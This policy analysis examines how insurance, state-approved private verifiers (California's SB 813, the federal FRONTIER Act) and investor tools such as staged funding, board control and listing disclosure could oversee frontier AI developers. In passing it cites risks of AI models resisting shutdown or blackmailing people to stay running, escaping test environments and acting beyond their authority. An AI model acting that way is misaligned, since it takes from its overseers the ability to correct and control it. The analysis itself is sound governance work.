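Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. American utilities were largely unwilling to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers did not offer. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 clarified who was liable for an accident, required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses beyond it. Insurers then pooled their resources in a joint body, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its engineers inspect each plant and can add a surcharge to the premium. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's own findings, so they seem to reflect real differences between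 plants.

An amendment in 1975 added a second layer, in which all operators share the losses from a major accident that exceed the first layer's limit. This gave each operator a financial interest in the others' safety, but it would owe nothing until an accident happened. Operators set up serious oversight of one another only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They then formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges premiums in advance. An operator must join the industry's inspection institute to buy this cover, and the institute's findings now affect the premium. Friedman's plan to share liability among AI developers resembles the 1975 layer, so developers might also wait for a major accident before they organise to oversee one another.

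Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the risk well with very little data. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, these rates mean one accident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer. However, insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, so the high premiums may have reflected caution as much as knowledge.

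The nuclear precedent has other limits. American Nuclear Insurers already covered operators at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Plants have become much safer since, but it is hard to separate the insurers' contribution from the federal regulator's. The pool has not substantially increased its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. An inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, while a frontier developer may replace its best model within months.

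### What developers can buy now

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings. It found that misinformation dominated the incidents and that lawsuits centred on intellectual property. Insurers can use such records to price cover for false statements or copyright claims, but the records are little help in pricing cover for an attack by an escaped AI agent.

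RAND also identified five ways AI could cause losses to build up across different kinds of insurance. Many businesses depend on the same few models, so one fault could affect thousands at once. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. If a faulty model led 10,000 businesses to claim $1 million each, insurers would owe $10 billion.

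Some insurers are therefore withdrawing cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims, and a narrower one leaves physical harm covered. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but does not require it to, and AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the ones it asked for. Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Marsh, the largest broker, has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions.

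Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI, mostly in small amounts. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, so a developer would need 40 of these policies to reach Trout's $2 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a company with $5 million of cyber cover might collect only $500,000 on an AI claim. From January 2027, the insurer Cowbell will cover small and medium-sized American businesses when their AI agents act beyond the authority they were given, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out any frontier model.

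The insurer QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they follow the Act's governance rules. This condition encourages compliance. But a fine deters a developer much less if an insurer pays it, so a legislature may want to forbid such cover for frontier developers.

The largest AI developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance. In 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the *Financial Times*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says developers would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but it doesn't exist.

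Anthropic has since said much the same to investors in the registration statement for its share offering, which it filed on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. The company warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by National Law Review. It adds that it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list even remote risks in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of a shortage. But insurers and brokers with policies to sell also describe one.

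### Requiring cover that nobody sells

If a law required $2 billion of private cover today, frontier developers would have to stop work or officials would have to ignore the law. To avoid both outcomes, Trout proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to impose a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the state makes insurers share a risk that none of them will take alone. Developers would pay higher premiums and have less say than in a mutual. US insurers are already exempt from much of federal antitrust law, but Trout notes that a mutual still could not arbitrarily exclude a rival developer.

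A legislature could also divide the required cover into layers. If five developers each need $2 billion of cover, each could bear the first $100 million of any loss itself, buy the next $300 million from commercial insurers and get the remaining $1.6 billion from a mutual insurer. If every member pays in $320 million, the mutual can meet one full claim. Each contribution would be small compared with what Anthropic raised in its share offering. But developers train their models in similar ways, so the same flaw could cause accidents at two of them. If both made full claims, the mutual would owe $3.2 billion and have only half of it. The legislature would have to specify whether the members or the government must pay the rest and, if the government, what it charges for that guarantee.

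Developers that belong to a mutual insurer would know the technology and could lend the insurer engineers, but they might also agree to enforce safety standards loosely on one another. Trout responds that no single member would control the board, but three careless developers could still outvote two careful ones. A public regulator would therefore need the power to see the mutual's inspection reports and overrule weak standards. Trout worries that successful private regulation could discourage governments from developing their own expertise.

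Cover can also disappear after a mandate takes effect. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001, then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major building projects stalled because banks would not lend without it, and the US government had to intervene. After a first AI catastrophe, a developer that had done nothing wrong might be unable to renew its policy. The law could let the developer buy temporary cover from the state, at a price based on its risk, while the mutual or the insurers rebuilt their funds.

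Until enough cover is available, a legislature could require developers to report how much insurance they have, what it excludes and which insurers have turned them down. It could also require them to work through disaster scenarios with insurers, as the American terrorism insurance programme does. Trout finds that insurers price the catastrophes they have thought of reasonably well, but price unforeseen ones badly. If an insurer refuses cover after studying a developer's safeguards, the regulator should ask the insurer what it found.

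## Choosing and paying private verifiers

An insurer inspects a developer because it would have to pay for an accident, whereas a private verifier does so for a fee and usually pays nothing if an accident happens anyway. Some American lawmakers have still turned to private verifiers, mainly because they doubt officials understand frontier models well enough to judge them. But even a verifier that understands a model may approve it too easily if the developer is its customer.

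### A market in regulators

Hadfield, who proposed the register of frontier models, developed the idea with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a market in which the government requires AI companies to buy regulatory services from competing private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits. Each company contracts with one regulator and submits to its requirements, and the government can authorise the regulator to collect fines.

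For example, a government might decide that no model may give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. One private regulator might check this by paying biologists to question the model, and another by using a second AI model to generate thousands of requests. Clark and Hadfield's earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that the two would compete on cost rather than quality, because each must show that its methods achieve the government's outcome to get and keep a licence. Competing on cost gives them a reason to invent cheaper tests.

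The government therefore has to tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome. It can do this for everyday accidents by counting them, but catastrophes are too rare for that to work. Suppose a good regulator holds each client's yearly chance of a catastrophe to 0.1%, while a bad one lets it rise to 1%. If each has five clients for five years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 98% for the good regulator and 78% for the bad one. Officials would usually see no catastrophe from either, so they would have to judge the two by something they can observe sooner, such as how often each finds faults that officials have planted in a test model.

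Ball borrows heavily from Hadfield and Clark but lets developers decide whether to take part.

| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies the government chooses to regulate | Developers that volunteer |
| Who sets the outcome | The government | The law limits the aim to preventing injury and loss of property; private bodies set the standard of care |
| Who designs the tests | Private regulators | Private bodies |
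| Who pays | The regulated company | Normally the developer |
| Who can revoke a licence | The government | A government commission |

In Ball's version, the commission would include the heads of some technical agencies and outside appointees. It would license private bodies based on their technical ability and independence and review them periodically, but would have no broad power to write rules. The private bodies would publish the standards and audit each developer once a year. The liability shield would not protect a certified developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and a private body could withdraw the shield from a developer that broke the body's standards.

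Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a body's licence, every developer certified by that body loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose the protection is worth $50 million to a developer, and a lenient body would save it $10 million in compliance costs. Choosing the lenient body is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing the protection by less than 20 percentage points.

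Ball admits that revoking a body's licence is a blunt instrument. If one body has certified most of the frontier developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's accident. The commission might therefore hesitate to do it, and developers could choose the same body because they expect that hesitation. A legislature could prevent this by limiting how many frontier developers a single body may certify.

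### What legislatures have passed and proposed

California's SB 813 started out close to Ball's model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have had the attorney general designate private certifiers and courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The legislature later removed both provisions. It passed the rewritten bill on 30 August 2026, and the governor signed it on 9 September, although an August essay, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, reported that the bill had failed.

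SB 813, as enacted, directs a state agency to designate *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditing more broadly. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit that a company needs to comply with state law must first register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The table compares both laws with Connecticut's pilot (described by AI Frontiers) and the federal FRONTIER Act.

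| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Connecticut's pilot | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Law | Bill |
| Who approves verifiers | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, through a register | Consumer-protection department, up to five IVOs | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Use | Voluntary | No duty to have an audit, but auditors must register | A pilot lasting several years | Compulsory for the largest developers |
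| Who picks the verifier | The developer | The developer, subject to conflict-of-interest rules | Normally the developer, from the approved IVOs | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Legal effect | An audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it | Unregistered auditing becomes unlawful | A certificate helps in court but is not a full shield | Failure to hire an IVO brings a fine |

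The reward for an audit under SB 813 is uncertain, because nobody yet knows how much weight a court will give the audit. A developer that expects a bad report also has little reason to commission one, so the audits are most likely to cover companies that expect to do well.

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. Nine days after signing the bill, Governor Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved that deadline to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq. The auditor register was originally due by January 2029, and Mondaq's article gives two new dates for it, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The December date is more plausible because it appears in the article's list of deadlines and fits its statement that the order brought some dates forward by about a year.

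The order also directed the agency to recommend by 16 November 2026 whether IVOs could work on site at frontier developers, and whether they should verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. On-site IVOs would resemble embedded evaluators, except that the state would have vetted them. SB 813 does not oblige any developer to admit an IVO, so the legislature would have to act to make on-site work or verification compulsory.

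#### What the federal bill would add

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. It would make IVOs compulsory for any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A developer that spent $30 billion on training but had sold only $4 billion of services would not need one, however dangerous its models were. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

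The bill is strongest on access. A developer would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models it uses only internally. SB 813 gives an IVO no right of access. The federal IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the official copy first. When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind the conclusions. Under the bill, a developer could redact the public version of a report, but officials could see the whole report and the material supporting it.

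The bill also gives different reviewers two questions that are often confused in audits. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor annually to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The IVO's question matters more, because a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit every year.

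It is also much harder to answer, because the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate how much good a model will do, as well as how likely it is to cause a disaster. Two competent IVOs could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate, because one expected the model to cure more diseases.

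If an IVO finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about it. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Refusing access or failing to respond could cost the developer $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, a developer could meet the deadline with a plan to do very little, receive a critical opinion and continue as planned. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then order the developer to stop. For less urgent weaknesses, the pressure to act would come mostly from publicity.

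The duty to hire an IVO would begin no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. A legislature could avoid this by having a government institute do the assessments until a private IVO is ready.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors aimed this clause at Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A later version would preserve state laws that are more protective, so the future of state rules on verification depends on which text Congress passes. AB 1405 might survive either version, because its duties fall on auditors.

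### What a false pass is worth

AI Frontiers objects that in all these schemes the developer typically selects and pays the organisation that judges it. Suppose a verifier finds a serious fault in a client's safeguards. If it fails the client, the client will hire someone else, and the verifier will lose $30 million in future fees. If it passes the client, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes the false pass. An honest report is the better choice financially only if exposure would cost the verifier more than

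$30 million / 0.1 = $300 million.

SB 813 forbids an IVO to accept a fee that depends on the result, and the FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual audits. Under these rules, the verifier receives this year's fee whether the client passes or fails, but a verifier that fails a client could still lose next year's contract. The $30 million consists entirely of future contracts, so the rules don't protect it.

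The threat of losing its licence might not deter the verifier either. If it has five clients worth $30 million each, revocation would cost it $150 million. At a 10% chance of exposure, that is an expected loss of $15 million, half the $30 million it would lose by telling the truth. It would need ten such clients for the expected loss to reach $30 million, and there may not be ten frontier developers of that size. A fine of $300 million would probably bankrupt a specialist firm long before the firm had paid it in full.

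A designer can also reduce the fees at stake or make exposure more likely. The table shows how much each change would lower the loss needed to keep the verifier honest.

| Arrangement | Fees at stake | Chance of exposure | Loss needed on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $30m | 10% | $300m |
| Pooled fees, developer still chooses | $30m | 10% | $300m |
| Public assignment, with $3m of other work from the client | $3m | 10% | $30m |
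| Rotation, one year left, successor checks earlier work | $10m | 40% | $25m |
| Developer chooses, officials re-inspect half of all passes | $30m | 40% | $75m |

With *pooled fees*, developers pay a levy into a common fund, which pays the verifiers. Pooling makes verifiers more independent only if someone other than the developer chooses them. If the developer can still switch verifiers, a verifier that loses the client also loses the payment from the fund.

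Under *public assignment*, a government office matches verifiers to developers, and a developer cannot dismiss its verifier. The verifier's future fees therefore no longer depend on pleasing the developer. The verifier may still hope to sell the developer consulting or other services, so the law should ban or tightly limit those sales. Assignment also removes the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce cheaper tests. Verifiers could compete for government contracts instead, but the office would then need to be able to recognise a good test.

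*Rotation* limits how long a verifier can serve the same client. A verifier in its last year has less to lose by offending the client, and its successor may discover what it missed. The example assumes that successors expose 40% of false passes. They may expose fewer if the same developer hires them, since a reputation for exposing predecessors' mistakes would not attract clients. Each new verifier must also spend months learning how the developer works. If only two organisations are qualified, they will take turns with the same client.

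In the last row, officials re-examine half of all passes and detect 80% of the false ones they re-examine, so they expose 40% of all false passes. The loss needed falls to $75 million, and revoking the licence of a verifier with five clients would cost it twice that. Re-inspection therefore makes the threat of revocation effective without a huge fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could similarly demand an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Giving that assessment to a different IVO would be worthwhile.

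#### Liability for verifiers

A legislature could instead let victims sue a verifier that passed a dangerous model. But lawsuits usually follow accidents, and most false passes never lead to one. If failing a dangerous model would lose a verifier $30 million in fees, and passing it has a 1% chance of causing an accident that victims can trace to the verifier, liability would deter the false pass only if the verifier expected to pay more than $3 billion after such an accident. Few verifiers could pay that, and those that could might refuse to enter the business.

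The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless the victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill also forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations, but its enforcement provisions on verification impose fines only on developers. An IVO would therefore be deterred mainly by the risk of losing its licence.

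Full liability could leave the country without verifiers, but the proposed immunity goes further than it needs to. A legislature could cap a verifier's liability at a multiple of its fees and require it to carry insurance or post a bond for that amount. It could also fine a verifier for a careless pass, even if no accident followed.

### Paying verifiers for catches or for vigilance

A government that pays verifiers itself still has to decide what to pay them for. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use a model of private regulators and AI companies to argue that rewarding verifiers for each violation they find does not work.

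In the model, each verifier first decides whether to invest in good testing. Good testing costs one unit more than poor testing and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor testing detects nothing. The companies see which kind of verifier they face before deciding how to behave. Some always develop AI safely, some never do, and some do only when the verifier is good.

The companies race in pairs for a large prize. In the main example, an unsafe company develops AI 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. A verifier that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. The interesting cases are in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if companies took precautions but the companies prefer to skip them.

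The government can offer 1.2 units per company in either of two ways. A *bounty incentive* pays the verifier only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A *vigilant incentive* pays it every time, unless it misses unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. The table gives the verifier's profit in each case.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good testing | Bounty, poor testing | Vigilant, good testing | Vigilant, poor testing |
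|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only when testing is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a verifier that invests in good testing deters the companies from taking risks, so it finds nothing to report and loses its investment. It does better by testing poorly, and the companies then go back to taking risks. Under the vigilant incentive, a verifier that tests well is paid because the companies behaved safely, while one that tests poorly misses their unsafe behaviour and loses the payment.

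Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 verifiers and 50 companies that gradually copied their more successful peers. With bounties, no verifier kept investing in good testing, and companies in the dilemma zone behaved as if nobody were regulating them. With vigilant incentives, many verifiers invested and unsafe behaviour fell, though some of it persisted. One cause is that once companies are reliably safe, a poor tester earns 1.2 for doing nothing (first row of the table), so verifiers grow complacent and some companies start taking risks again.

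Bounties have other drawbacks that the model leaves out. A verifier paid for each violation it finds may exaggerate its findings, and companies will treat it as an enemy. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can accidentally create a bounty if verifiers win work by being known for the violations they uncover.

#### How far the result carries

If the government discovers every miss, the vigilant payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good testing, which is why 1.2 is enough in the example. But suppose good testing costs a verifier $5 million more a year, and the government discovers only one miss in ten. A poor tester then keeps 90% of its payments on average, so the payment has to exceed $5 million / 0.1 = $50 million before good testing is worthwhile. As with the false pass, the remedy is for the government to have its own inspectors, and Bova and colleagues accept that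 vigilant incentives depend on them.

The model also assumes that the government pays the verifiers. Bova and colleagues expect that if the market set the price, companies would pay more to verifiers they thought would be lenient. They mention collusion and capture as problems but leave them for later research. The model's fifty companies, which imitate one another, also poorly represent a handful of frontier developers that can plan ahead and hire lawyers. Still, a verifier whose good testing deters violations cannot support itself on bounties for catching them. This qualitative warning holds despite the model's limits because it follows from the order of moves alone.

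A second conclusion, that private verifiers are preferable to government inspectors, is less secure. Bova and colleagues compared their market with a government that inspected companies directly, at the same detection rate. The government deterred all unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, which the market did not. But it slowed companies down even when the risk was too small to justify it, whereas private verifiers stopped investing in such cases. Bova and colleagues prefer the market for this reason, because officials rarely know how large the risk is. However, they also find that needless regulation stops mattering much once AI can do enough harm to outsiders. For catastrophic risks, their model gives little reason to prefer private verifiers to an equally skilled public inspector.

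The FRONTIER Act contains a version of the vigilant incentive. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This would give an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing. It might also recommend every precaution it could think of to protect itself, and officials would then have to work out which recommendations mattered.

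### Capture and expertise

*Capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Private verifiers are especially vulnerable because most people who understand frontier models have worked for frontier developers, and many still own shares in them. Ball would consider making verifiers' staff sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off verifiers' boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules would help, but each would also shrink the small pool of experts verifiers can draw on.

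Legislators can weaken rules for verifiers before enacting them, as California's AB 1405 shows. An early version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the official summary of the enacted version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the client soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient. California's SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on its standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, alongside safety experts. Developers will therefore help decide what counts as a good verifier. They have useful knowledge, and rivals may check one another's claims, but they share an interest in undemanding criteria.

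Some of the idea's promoters also have a stake in it. Clark's company would have to buy the services he proposed. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned his proposal into model legislation and backed SB 813. Their arguments may still be right, but a legislator should get advice on the licensing rules from people who won't buy or sell verification.

Defenders of private verification reply that government agencies would do worse. Agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, write rules slowly, and get captured too. An official who cannot interpret a test report has to trust the developer's explanation of it. A private verifier can hire scarce specialists more easily, and competition gives it some reason to keep its methods current. METR's work at Anthropic supports part of this reply, since METR had the skill to disagree with the company about whether its models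 had crossed a warning threshold.

The reply is persuasive about who should run the tests, but less so about who should oversee the testers. Before licensing an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its plan was adequate to control catastrophic risk. Making that finding would take much of the expertise that agencies supposedly lack. The bill would let panels of outside experts advise on licences, but many of them would come from the same industry.

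Officials can give the same model to two IVOs and compare the results, which is easier than testing every model themselves. If only one IVO finds that the model can help a chemist make a nerve agent, an official can ask both for their transcripts without knowing much chemistry. Agreement is less informative, because both IVOs may use the same tests and miss the same problems. A few public employees who can design a different test would help more here than a third IVO.

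The number of verifiers also affects whether officials can discipline them. If only two IVOs can assess a frontier model, revoking one licence gives the other a monopoly and leaves several developers without the assessment the law requires. The Under Secretary would therefore be reluctant to revoke either licence, and both IVOs would know it. The bill would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs. If the number stayed low, Congress would need a public team that could take over a failed verifier's clients, so that officials could revoke a licence without suspending inspections.

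## What investors can require

An investor who reads a verifier's critical report can act on it without waiting for a regulator, by refusing to invest, attaching conditions to the money or voting for new directors. Investors have more influence before a private developer has their money, when a large fund can ask for almost anything, than years later, when someone buying a few shares on the stock exchange has to accept terms the developer has already agreed with others.

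| Tool | Who can use it | Evidence it needs | When it loses force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before investing | Venture funds, sovereign funds, cloud companies | Test results, incident records, audit reports | Other investors will pay without asking |
| Conditions on later payments | The same investors | An event that both sides can verify | The developer can replace the money cheaply |
| Board seats and votes | Large early investors; later, holders of voting shares | Internal reports to the board | Founders or a trust hold the majority |
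| Loan covenants | Banks, bondholders, suppliers that lend | A fact that clearly shows a breach | The developer can repay from its own cash |
| Disclosure at listing | Anyone who reads the prospectus | Specific facts about tests and incidents | The warnings are too general to compare or disprove |
| Shareholder resolutions | Holders of voting shares, such as public pension funds | Public information | Insiders can outvote everyone else |
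| Sale | Shareholders who are free to sell, which index funds mostly are not | Public information | Someone else buys at the same price |

### Private funding rounds

An investor's most useful questions are about facts that a developer could be caught misstating. How many times in the past year did a model get out of a test environment, and who noticed first? Which models did staff use before testing was complete? Who can stop a release, and when did they last do so? A fund without technical staff can ask for an independent audit to check the answers. Investors should also ask how much of a catastrophic loss the developer's insurance would not cover.

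A developer with plenty of other offers can ignore such questions. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. A fund that withdrew a $500 million offer over an unanswered question would have removed less than 4% of the money. The investment firm ICONIQ, a lead investor in the round, had more influence. Its partner Divesh Makan said in Anthropic's (2025) announcement that the investment reflected "our belief in their values". But that belief gave ICONIQ no remedy if the company changed course, and five months later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

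Investors can penalize a developer for breaking a condition by paying in stages. Suppose a fund gives a developer $10 billion now and promises another $10 billion in a year if an outside evaluator has confirmed by then that the developer monitors its internal models. If the developer breaks the condition and raises the second $10 billion elsewhere on terms that cost it 3% more, it loses $300 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to accept monitoring that costs less than $300 million, but not to accept a delay that costs $1 billion.

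Large AI investments already come in stages. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts Amazon's total commitment to Anthropic at up to $33 billion, some of it tied to milestones. The publicly reported conditions in deals like this are commercial, though private contracts may contain other kinds. A cloud company could threaten to withhold computing as well as money, but it would be hard to persuade to impose a safety condition because it earns more when the developer trains more models.

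### Who elects the directors

Directors see internal reports and can replace the chief executive, so an early investor often asks for a board seat. Anthropic has largely separated ownership from this power. The table combines Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, with details from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

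| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
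| N | Amazon, Google and other partners; Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The co-founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more stock does not dilute it, and a founder can give away nearly all their own shares without losing their say. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which reduces what they would personally gain from a risky but profitable release. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders had never had extra votes and wanted them partly as protection from shareholder pressure.

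These votes could last for decades. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a wind-down begins only after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, and it takes another 450 days. Even then, shareholders would gain power slowly. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, explains that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all their directors in one election.

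The trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs, have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei itself but could appoint directors willing to do so. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought in 2023 that a boardroom crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which would leave it better protected from investors than from the people it is meant to oversee.

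Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but these Class N shares carry almost no votes. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares and gain votes, but the founders keep their 50.1% of the votes.

OpenAI's structure gives its nonprofit more direct control. After a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest, though later funding rounds will have changed these figures. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. But under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the OpenAI company's directors must consider only OpenAI's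 mission when they decide safety and security questions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) calls Anthropic's public benefit status a bigger deal than OpenAI's foundation, but on paper, OpenAI's investors have less say over safety than Anthropic's.

### Loan covenants

A covenant is a promise in a loan contract. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can charge more interest or demand its money back. A lender could require a developer to deliver an independent evaluator's report every six months. This would be easier to enforce than a covenant to "keep models safe", because nobody could dispute whether the report had arrived.

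Lenders have reason to be more cautious than shareholders, because they receive the same interest however well a new model sells but may lose everything if the developer fails. How much they can demand depends on how much the developer needs their money. If a late report added one percentage point to the interest rate on a $10 billion loan, the developer would pay an extra $100 million a year, which is enough to get the report delivered on time but little more. Demanding the whole $10 billion back would not frighten a developer like Anthropic, which held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

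Amazon is a lender to Anthropic as well as a shareholder and supplier. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon put in $8 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and also offers a credit facility. Anthropic can draw on the facility as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing, until 30 months after the listing. A lender could write a similar contract that released credit only after an evaluator had checked how the developer secured the new computing.

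Even a cautious lender has no reason to price in the very worst outcomes. Mowshowitz observes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's bonds and shares would perform identically. The bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. A regulator may be able to infer from their interest rate how likely investors think bankruptcy is, but not how likely they think human extinction is.

### Disclosure at listing

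Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, 24 days after publishing its registration statement. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70–78. The sale raised $81.3 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC invested another $26 billion privately. All six supply chips, components or computing. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The shares closed their first day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

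CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes some of the warnings available to these buyers. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. It also said that criminals might use the models to develop weapons. Models that help build their successors could pass on faults that are hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them.

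If a developer warns only that its models might resist shutdown, investors can't tell how often they have done so. A securities regulator could require every listed developer to report the same few figures each year, such as the number of times its models escaped their restrictions, the number of models it used internally before it finished testing them, and the largest loss it could neither insure against nor pay for. Investors could then compare developers, and it would be easier to prove that a figure was false than that a warning was misleading.

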